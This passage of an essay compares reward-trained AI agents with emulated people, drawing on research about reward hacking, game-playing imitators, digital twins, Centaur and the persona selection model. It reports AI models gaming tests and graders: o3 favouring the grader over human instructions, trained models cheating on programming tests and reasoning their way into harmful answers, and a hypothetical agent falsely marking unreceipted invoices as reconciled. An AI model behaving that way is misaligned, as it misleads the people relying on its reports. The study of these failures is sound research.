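Turner also argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue reward. He points out that evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who care about food, children and status, and who use contraception.

Rogero describes a real case from 2026 in which OpenAI rewarded its models for having a "Nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. The simplest explanation is that the reward strengthened a habit, which then appeared in conversations where it earned no reward.

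Turner's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. It applies to methods that adjust the policy directly, as in the program-repair example. Other methods calculate the value of every state and choose the best, and with enough calculation they do converge on the highest reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online forum question, cites a reply to Turner in which the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner answers that proofs of such convergence require the agent to try everything, which no real agent could survive.

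He also says he hadn't analysed language models, an omission that matters more now. His robot starts with no concept of reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model learns about rewards, graders and tests from text before its reinforcement learning begins. If it passes a test while reasoning about what the grader will accept, training strengthens that reasoning.

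This seems to happen in practice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's o3. As Rogero describes the study, they trained the model to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, to see what it would do when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

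That is harder to reconcile with Turner's robot than the goblins are. It still falls short of what he means by a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. A model might favour the grader because it has learned that the grader defines the task. Ordinary cheating on programming tests doesn't settle the question either, because both an agent that wants reward and one with a habit of making tests pass would cheat. If someone switched off the scoring and told them so, the agent that wants reward would have no more reason to cheat, but the one with the habit might carry on.

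### Agents that start from human text

The CoastRunners agent learned one game from scratch, with only the score to guide it. Today's leading agents start as models of human writing, which developers then train with reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys several kinds of this training. Some use ratings from people or other AI models, and others use automatic checks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Developers may also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behavior moves away from what it was before reinforcement learning.

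Unlike the boat, an agent like this can draw on human concepts, manners and even human-like characters from its training text, and the reward for a programming test gives it no reason to lose most of them. It often takes account of more than the score, which someone who predicted its behaviour from the objective alone would not expect.

But a broad background doesn't protect an agent when the reward favors behavior that conflicts with that background. Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of principles, one of which was never to game an evaluation. When the researchers then rewarded cheating on programming tasks, these versions learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward them for following the principles during that training didn't reduce the cheating.

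In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The models with principles learned more slowly, but ended up answering almost as often as the original model. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with principles first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers.

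The earlier training still had some effect. On short written tasks unlike the programming problems, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counted words like "grateful", the models with principles cheated less than the original model did after the same training.

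## How do the two differ when given the same task?

Suppose a firm has 100 invoices to reconcile, which means matching each one to a receipt before marking it as done, and 8 of them have no receipt. The firm gives all 100 to an emulated bookkeeper and an identical set to a task-focused agent that earns one point for every invoice it marks as reconciled. By evening, the bookkeeper has reconciled 62 invoices, sent queries about the 8 and left 30 for tomorrow, while the agent has marked all 100 as reconciled, including the 8 without receipts.

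The agent has done more real work, since 92 of its marks are correct. But the other 8 are false, and the books don't show which ones. The bookkeeper has left a list of problems and an obviously unfinished pile.

The example assumes an agent that has learned to earn the highest possible score. An agent that was first trained on human text might flag the missing receipts.

### Changing the rules

Suppose the manager checks one mark in ten at random and deducts c points for each false mark she finds. Marking an invoice that has no receipt is then worth, on average,

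1 − c/10

points. With a penalty of 5, a false mark still gains half a point, so the agent goes on marking all 100. With a penalty of 20, it loses a point, so the agent marks 92 and leaves the other 8 alone.

That removes the worst difference between the two. But the agent still sends no queries, because a query earns nothing unless the missing receipt might arrive in time to earn a point. The penalty also applies only to what the manager can detect. If she only checks that a file is attached, the agent can score just as well by attaching any file.

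Now suppose the firm pays the bookkeeper for each invoice she marks. Her response depends on her character and circumstances. She might skip lunch, finish 80 and still query the 8. A less careful bookkeeper might approve two small invoices from a supplier she has known for years, and one with rent due tomorrow might approve all 8. Being paid per invoice makes her more like the agent, but she still wants many other things. She will still go home at some point, and she may refuse to sign something she thinks is fraudulent.

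The two can differ in at least six ways, and the firm can reduce most of these differences if it anticipates them.

| Difference | Emulated bookkeeper | Agent with one point per mark | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aims | Accurate books, her manager's good opinion, an evening at home | A high score | More terms in the reward |
| When to stop | When she is tired or has done enough for one day | When no more points are available | A time limit, or a cost for each hour |
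| Side effects | Avoids annoying a supplier she will need next month | Ignores effects that don't change the score | Penalties for harms that someone has foreseen |
| Response to correction | May argue or sulk, but usually changes how she works | Changes if the correction affects the reward, or if training has taught it to follow instructions | Rewards for accepting corrections |
| Variety between individuals | Another person's emulation would work differently | Copies of the agent work alike | Using many copies of one bookkeeper |
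| New situations | Does what the original would have done | Depends on the habits that training left | Training on more varied tasks |

Adding more terms to the reward wouldn't make the agent's aims quite like hers. The designers have to add the terms into a single number, so a large enough gain on one can outweigh a loss on any other. If a complaint from a supplier takes 3 points off the reward, the agent does best by accepting a complaint whenever doing so earns 4 extra marks. People make trades like this too, but most also have some things they won't trade.

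The two respond differently to correction. If the manager called partway through the task to say that one supplier had been billing twice, the bookkeeper would stop marking that supplier's invoices and probably go back over the ones she had already done. Going back could only lower the agent's score, unless the reward gave credit for it.

### Predicting chess moves

Because no emulated person exists, nobody can run this comparison directly. Researchers have instead compared programs that imitate people with programs built to score well, mostly in games, where they can record every choice. An imitator is a poorer stand-in for a person than an emulation would be, so these studies are better evidence of how reward-trained agents differ from people than of how emulated people would behave.

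In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from the online chess site Lichess to predict the move a person would play rather than the best move. They trained nine versions of a program, Maia, each on 12 million games between players at one skill level. Then they gave Maia and two standard engines about 500,000 positions from other games at each level and counted how often each program chose the human's move.

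Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead for the strongest move, chose the same move as human players 33–41% of the time. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, reached at most 46%, and Maia reached 52.9%. Maia also almost always predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did.

Chess sites often weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it searches, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this didn't make it play like a weak human. Every version they tested matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the deepest search gave the best predictions for players at almost every level. Adding search to Maia made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Likewise, slowing the invoice agent to 62 marks a day wouldn't make it work like the bookkeeper.

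Some of the engines' matches with people came from positions that leave little choice. If only one move wins back a lost piece, nearly everyone plays it, and so does an engine. A person and a task-focused agent will look most alike on tasks with one sensible way to proceed, so an employer who tested them only on such tasks would learn little about how differently they might behave elsewhere.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the latest version, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions. It matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. They also used the same kind of neural network in Leela, and trained it on games Leela had played against itself. That network made Leela much stronger, and it went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The two networks differ in size, but one plays like a person and the other like an engine mainly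 because they learned from different games.

A score of 57.1% may be closer to the limit than it sounds. The courier takes the main road on 70% of mornings, so even a perfect model of her would be right only 70% of the time if it had to name one route each day. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for predicting chess players' moves, but it is certainly below 100%.

Most versions of Maia predict a typical player at some level of skill, whereas an emulation would copy one person. According to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling how individuals play, researchers in 2022 raised Maia's accuracy by 4–5 percentage points by training it further on one player's games. This took at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 the original Maia was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from players with similar styles and needs only about 20 games. Other programs can recognise players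 from their games with high accuracy. People of equal strength therefore play in recognisably different ways, even though they are all trying to win.

### Sharing a kitchen

Two cooks sharing a kitchen need to understand each other's habits, whereas a chess player can win without understanding the opponent's. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it, and both get the same reward for each soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the game to test how well AI cooks work with people.

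Some of Carroll and colleagues' agents learned by self-play, playing with copies of themselves. In a competitive game, such an agent can safely assume its opponent will play perfectly, because any mistake helps the agent. In a cooperative game, the same assumption can lower the score the partners earn together. In one of their illustrations, an agent chooses a path that would earn 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they earn 1.

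The team also trained a model to imitate human players, using about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They then used reinforcement learning to train another agent with that model as its partner. They recruited 60 people online and paired each person with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored clearly higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

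The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen, people used both pots, but the agents used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents moved as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. These habits formed because the agents had never trained with a partner who did things differently, not because the reward favoured rigidity.

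This result only partly favors imitation over reward, because the better agent also learned from a reward. Carroll and colleagues also tested a pure imitator, pairing it with a second human model in place of a person. The imitator generally did better than the self-play agents but worse than the agent trained with a human model. To work well with people, an agent needed both a reward for scoring and some experience of partners who behaved like people.

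Later work suggests that the experience needn't come from human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes an agent trained with a varied population of other agents. It scored higher with people than an agent trained with a human model, and people preferred it. One possible reason is that the human models were too narrow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by such models and by real players, and found that the models didn't cover the full range of what people did.

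In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They asked 73 people to play with six types of agent in two kitchens. Their agent had not trained in either kitchen or on human games, but it scored highest with people, who also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. When pairs of agents were tested in 100 new kitchens, those that had learned in a single kitchen mostly failed. None of the agents that played with people had trained with a human model, so the study doesn't show whether adding human data would have helped further.

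Reward training can therefore produce an agent that is a good colleague but doesn't act like a person. The firm might find it pleasant to work with and still be unable to predict its choices from what a human bookkeeper would do.

People also change how they work to suit their partner. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved over several rounds of the cooking game Overcooked as they developed shared strategies. With an AI partner, people did more of the serving and left more of the onions to the agent, though the team's score didn't change. An emulated bookkeeper would probably adjust to a new colleague in the same way, but only if her model included the plasticity needed for learning.

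### Diplomacy and the pull of human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players must cooperate to win, but any of them can break an agreement. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves. An agent called DORA learned this version by self-play, without human data. It became better than any human at a two-player version, which requires no cooperation, but played poorly in the full game.

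Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a KL penalty to self-play. They first trained an imitator on human games and then rewarded their agent, Diplodocus, for

expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the agent's policy, τ is the imitator's, and D measures how far apart they are:

D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a))

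The sum is over all possible actions a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(r(a)/λ), where r(a) is the action's reward.

The courier can take a 10-minute main road or an 11-minute street. If τ is her own habit of taking the main road on 70% of mornings, the best policy takes it on 72% of mornings with λ = 10, 86% with λ = 1, and more than 99.99% with λ = 0.1. By changing λ, a designer can therefore choose almost any point between an imitator and an agent that only maximises reward.

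Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. With seven players, an even share of the points would be about 14%. The ranks below adjust for opponents' strength and cover the 43 people and agents that played at least five games.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
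|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Reinforcement learning against imitators of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is probably real. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is well within the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Three expert players judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three picked a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

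One of the other agents in the study began as an imitator of human players and then trained by self-play without the penalty. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, so a human starting point didn't keep its play human. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with a very small λ, which meant it played mostly for points. It did well by playing this way while assuming that other players stayed closer to human habits.

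More recent work on Diplomacy uses language models. *DipLLM* (2025) trains one to choose moves. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares messages that people sent in 4,000 games with messages from language models. Building rapport and offering reassurance were among the tactics that best predicted success. The study didn't test whether an agent that used these tactics would win more often. If it would, training an agent to win could also make it seem friendly, for as long as friendliness helped it win.

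### When an imitator isn't human enough

Imitation can also miss what makes behaviour human. Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, studied Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight over power cells. They trained an AI player on more than 7,900 hours of human play to press the buttons a person would.

The study then compared 123 people with 116 AI players, all using the same character. Some people were much more willing to fight than others, but nearly all the AI players ran away. The people spent about 56% of their time playing with allies, while the AI players spent about 70% of theirs alone.

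The AI players had never received a reward, so the result can't show how reward affects behaviour. The comparison was also uneven, because the 123 people were different individuals, each with at least three full games, while the 116 AI players were one-minute runs of the same network. It is therefore unsurprising that the AI players varied less. Their solitary play is harder to explain by the uneven comparison, because the network had learned from people who mostly stayed with their allies.

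The variety that Sharma and colleagues found comes from having many different people, so a single emulation wouldn't reproduce it. If a firm ran 100 copies of one bookkeeper, all 100 would have the same blind spot. People also aren't entirely consistent. Of 23 players who often used two particular characters, 11 switched between a fighting and a fleeing style when they changed character. A faithful emulation would have to copy these changes as well as the person's usual style.

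### People game measures too

The example exaggerates the contrast by pairing an honest bookkeeper with a dishonest agent, since people also cheat when their pay or punishment depends on a number. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2002) looked for cheating on standardised tests in Chicago's public schools by searching for classes with unexpected jumps in scores and suspiciously similar patterns of answers. It estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary by the study's publisher, NBER, gives the range as 3–5% and explains that the cheats altered pupils' test forms.

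Small changes in incentives greatly changed how many teachers cheated. Similarly, some AI agents cheated less when the answers were harder to reach. An emulation of one of these teachers would presumably alter test forms too if her school put her under the same pressure.

The Chicago figure of 4–5% is not comparable with the 80% rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on one difficult programming task. The Chicago figure is a minimum, and it counts only serious cases in ordinary classrooms over a year. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same task, the same reward and the same chance of getting caught.

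The Chicago study does show that people seldom pursue a reward at the expense of everything else. Many teachers worked under the same pressure, but the study found signs of serious cheating in only a small share of classrooms. Some of the other teachers may have cheated without leaving a pattern, and some may have held back for fear of getting caught. But a teacher can also decline to cheat because she likes her pupils or would be ashamed, while an agent that has learned only to raise scores has neither reason.

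People can be single-minded too. A gambler in debt may think of little except money, and an athlete may give up friends, sleep and a career for one Olympic race. An emulation of either would behave more like the agent than like the bookkeeper. But such people usually have other wants that can return. The gambler may stop when his daughter falls ill, and the athlete will probably want something else after the race. The number of aims a person acts on can vary from month to month, so this difference is a matter of degree.

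### Is a copy of a goal-directed person goal-directed?

Some AI researchers argue that a machine could act just like a goal-directed person, such as someone who pursues one aim for years, without being goal-directed itself. Suppose an assistant program helps a manager cut costs, then helps expand the business when the manager decides to do that instead. On their view, the program was following whatever goal the manager had, and never had its own goal of cutting costs. They expect such a program to be less likely than a person to try to stay switched on or gather resources for itself, because it would do these things only where the manager would.

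A program that learns by watching a manager can follow her when she changes her mind, as long as it is still learning. If its training ended while she was cutting costs, it would probably go on cutting costs after she had stopped, unless it had also learned how she decides what to aim for. In that case it would change course when she did, for the same reasons, and would be about as goal-directed as she is.

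The two sides also differ over what an imitator would do with an opportunity the person it imitates never had. If it could recognise that it was unsure what she would do, it might ask her or wait, and so gather fewer resources than she would. Otherwise it would have to extrapolate from her past choices. If offered a new source of money, it might then take it, ignore it or do something she would find absurd.

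An emulated person is a simpler case, because she starts with the original's goals and ways of changing them rather than getting her goals by watching someone. If the bookkeeper wanted a promotion before the scan, her emulation wants one too, and will look for allies and guard her position much as the original would have. She is as goal-directed as the original was. If the original were still alive and decided to retire, her emulation would retire only if she came to the same decision herself.

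## Can a machine learn to act like a person without a brain scan?

Researchers have proposed three ways to use evidence about people's behavior and brain activity in place of a brain scan. The first is to train a model on what people say and do, including their answers to questions, their choices and their writing. The second adds recordings of brain activity, which some people would agree to provide. In the third, engineers build human-like reasoning out of steps they can inspect. Nearly all the experimental evidence so far concerns the first.

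### Copying people from interviews and surveys

*Generative Agents* (2023) put characters run by a language model in a virtual town called Smallville. It then asked them what they planned to do the next morning, or what they would do if their breakfast were burning, and 100 people compared the answers. The characters weren't copies of real people, so the study could only test whether they were believable.

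Later work modelled real individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer new questions as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and tests it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The figures below count exact matches with the person's own answer.

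| Who or what gives the answer | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, every time | 59.3% |
| The model, given only facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The model, given the interview | 69.4% |
| The model, given the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, given the same and also trained on other participants' answers to the test questions | 75.2% |
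| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this study became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, the agents didn't match 85% of people's answers. They were 85% as accurate as the people themselves were when they answered again two weeks later. On that scale the best result from Claude is now 72.8/79.5, or 92%. But giving the most common answer every time scores 75% on the same scale, without using any information about the individual. A stricter measure is how much of the distance between the most common answer and the person's own consistency the model covers:

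(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

The model scores about two thirds on this measure. Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean a perfect copy, because a program can predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them. The courier who takes the main road on 70% of mornings makes the same choice on two given mornings only 58% of the time, but a program that always guesses the main road is right 70% of the time.

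Most of the benefit seems to come from fairly broad facts. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

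The interviews did not help the model predict what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, in which they could share, trust or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.29 on average when it had the interview and survey answers, and by 0.27 when it had only demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, an imitation of a bookkeeper might describe her principles well but predict poorly what she would do if the firm paid her per invoice.

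### When digital twins face new questions

A language model set up to answer as a particular person is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building such twins, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. Its twins were 87% as accurate in matching people's answers as the people themselves were when asked the same questions again. Accuracy here measures how close two answers are, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 is 83% accurate.

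For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They compared the people's answers with those of their digital twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, across 164 outcomes.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy (closeness) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
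| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with 14 demographic facts, but they did help the model rank people. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a full twin might predict 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point either way, but only the full twin correctly identifies who feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

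These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose best simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that twins were closer to the model's generic answers than to the people they represented. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.23. The difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues withheld the test questions and close duplicates, but the model could still see the person's other answers to the same survey. Someone's view of one government institution is a good clue to their view of another, but a much poorer one to whether they would share a particular news story.

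A group of digital twins can also get the average right while getting the individuals wrong. Randomly swapping answers among 1,000 twins, for example, would leave the average unchanged but match the answers to the wrong people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and found a similar problem. The twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment but gave little information about which people differed from it. Newer models and more personal information didn't reliably fix this. Such twins may be accurate enough for polling, but not for copying a particular person.

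### Too alike and too sensible

Digital twins differ from one another less than people do. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that answers based on demographics alone varied 70% as much as people's, and that interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%.

Twins also tend to be too well informed and too rational. In the 19 studies, they gave perfect answers to factual questions that people often got wrong, and they showed better intuition about numbers. People often change their minds about two products when a shop adds a third that few of them want, but the twins didn't show this effect. They stuck with a preselected option in a well-known experiment on defaults, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment.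 An imitator trained on text might therefore reproduce the human weaknesses that psychologists have written about and miss the others.

More personal information doesn't seem to fix this. In the study by Park and colleagues, it roughly halved seven common distortions but left the simulations just as excessively rational in the economic games. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) reports a related failure in a game where two players each ask for an amount of money from 11 to 20. Each receives what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. Good play depends on guessing how far ahead the other person is thinking. Nearly all the advanced methods in the study failed to reproduce people's spread of choices.

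*Identity from the Outside* points out that the interview study tested its agents on questionnaires and tasks. Nobody asked the participants' friends to tell the agents from the people they were modeled on, and nobody followed the agents over time. An agent that scored well on the surveys could fail either test within an hour of conversation.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

Psychology experiments record what people choose, so they may capture habits that people wouldn't mention in an interview. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) wrote out 160 such experiments in plain language, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. Nature published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

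The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, Centaur saw the instructions and what the person had done so far, and assigned a probability to each option. Its score was the average of

−ln(probability it gave to the option the person chose)

where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of standard psychological models 0.56. Converted back into probabilities, these scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychological models. The paper also reports an accuracy of 64%, but that figure comes from a single game in which Centaur had to guess what other people would do.

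Centaur also did better than the original Llama on experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, and another tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out.

### Predicting a person and standing in for her

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and then saw what the person had done. A stand-in for a person has to continue from its own choices. A program can predict a person's next choice well and still behave differently from that person when it runs on its own. Suppose a woman presses the left button 50 times and then the right button 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice gets 98 of 99 predictions right. But if the program starts with the left button and plays by itself, it never switches to the right.

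Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a weakness of this kind in Centaur. They used a game with two options, one of which paid off 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% after that. People notice such a change within several rounds and switch. Centaur switched only weakly when it played from its own earlier choices, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama behaved more like a person in this game, although it was worse at predicting choices.

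Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in three experiments, and reported that it behaved much like people. One of these was the "horizon task", which tests whether players explore more when they have more rounds left. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and found that Centaur didn't show the human pattern. The two teams measured different features of the choices, which may explain some of the disagreement. But these games last minutes, and a copy that has to run for years would need to do well on every such measure.

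Another criticism is that Centaur may not be responding to the experiment as a person would. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four experiments on which it did especially well and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models in all four. When they removed everything except the list of past choices, it still did better in two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate.

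That goes somewhat too far. People tend to repeat themselves, and a good model should pick that up. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it made some use of them. But the experiment does show that a model can score highly without understanding the task. If a manager changed the rules for approving invoices, a model of this kind might keep predicting the bookkeeper's old pattern.

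Some of Centaur's behaviour is plainly not human. *Science* (2025) reports critics' complaints that it can recall too many digits and react faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system works as people do. In the vocabulary of brain emulation, Centaur is a simulation. That doesn't count against using it to predict behaviour in familiar experiments, but it removes the main reason to trust it in unfamiliar ones.

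### Characters in a language model

Language models often seem human even when nobody has asked them to imitate a particular person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, and they say that others had the idea first.

To predict how a story continues when David secretly wants the job his friend Linda is applying for, a language model needs to track what David wants and what Linda knows. The model therefore learns to portray many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and colleagues, this training mostly selects one of these characters and refines it, including its personality, preferences and sense of humour.

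On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. In the strictest version of the idea, training works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model initially treats the Assistant as 90% likely to be a careful helper and 10% likely to be a saboteur. A helper would write insecure code without being asked 2% of the time, and a saboteur 50%. If developers train the model on one such piece of code, the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur rises to 0.05/(0.018 + 0.05), or about 74%. If the user had asked for insecure code as an exercise, both characters would probably have written it, so the example would barely change the probabilities. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes start expressing a wish to harm people, and why inoculation prompting can prevent it. Marks and colleagues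 compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting instead of bullying.

There is some direct evidence that language models borrow from human characters. OpenAI researchers looked inside a model that had turned malicious after narrow training and found an internal pattern that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Claude has also written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. It is hard to see why a developer would reward either statement, but a model that borrows from human characters could easily produce both.

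Marks and colleagues don't claim that the character explains everything. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask a harmless question about dice, and on tails, they would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the version without the later training typically gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the user's message, which Marks and colleagues think could have several explanations. They also expect that much longer training on tasks could give a model goals that don't belong to any character. However, they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

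If they are broadly right, a language model can be human-like without being like any particular human. The Assistant isn't copied from a person whose memories it could get wrong. When asked to play a particular survey respondent, it may still show some of its own helpful, knowledgeable character. Peng and colleagues found that twins trusted other people more than their originals did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They list training on human feedback as one possible cause.

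### Adding recordings of the brain

Brain recordings could help a model distinguish people who behave alike for different reasons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by Mineault and others, proposes "embodied digital twins". Unlike survey-based digital twins, these would be trained on both the brain activity and the behaviour of an animal or person, and would have a simulated body. Researchers would not need to slice up the brain or trace its wiring, because training would find some set of connections that reproduced the recordings.

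Those connections could fit the recordings and still be wrong, as can happen with models of fish larvae. Recordings from people also cover very few neurons, so the first good twins of this kind would presumably be of small animals.

Training on behaviour alone may bring a model slightly closer to the brain. Binz and colleagues used the internal activity of Centaur and of the original Llama to predict brain scans of 94 people who were playing a game. Centaur's activity gave better predictions, although Centaur had never been trained on brain data. This shows that Centaur and the brain share some information about the game, but not that they process it in the same way.

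In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Cole Wyeth suggests using brain recordings to help a machine learn to imitate one person. He starts from Yudkowsky's point that predicting someone can be harder than being that person. A program that acts like a courier only needs to pick a road each morning, but a program scored on predicting her has to work out how likely she is to take each one. This is easy for two roads but far harder for everything a person might say in a letter, and a learner might need to be cleverer than the person to do it well. Wyeth proposes giving the learner so much information about the person's brain that her next action is nearly certain. Predicting her then takes about as much work as simulating her.

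Brain recordings can make the learner's problem too easy. Suppose it has to predict whether the bookkeeper will approve an invoice, and it receives recordings of her brain up to the moment she presses the key. The recordings may already contain the command to her finger. The learner could score perfectly by reading that command, without learning anything about why she approves some invoices and queries others. It would then be unable to predict her decisions without the recordings.

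Wyeth therefore proposes to supply recordings that become steadily more out of date as training goes on. In symbols, the learner estimates

P(a(t) | n(up to t − d), s(up to t))

where a(t) is the person's action at time t, n is the recording of her brain, s is what she has seen and heard, and d is the delay. At first d is close to zero, and the learner only has to detect a choice she has already made. When d is a minute, it has to work out how her state a minute ago, together with the invoice now in front of her, leads to a decision. When d is a day, it also has to account for a night's sleep and whatever she learned in the meantime. Each increase forces the learner to do more of the brain's work itself. Starting with a long delay would defeat the purpose, because the learner would face the original, very hard prediction problem before it had learned anything.

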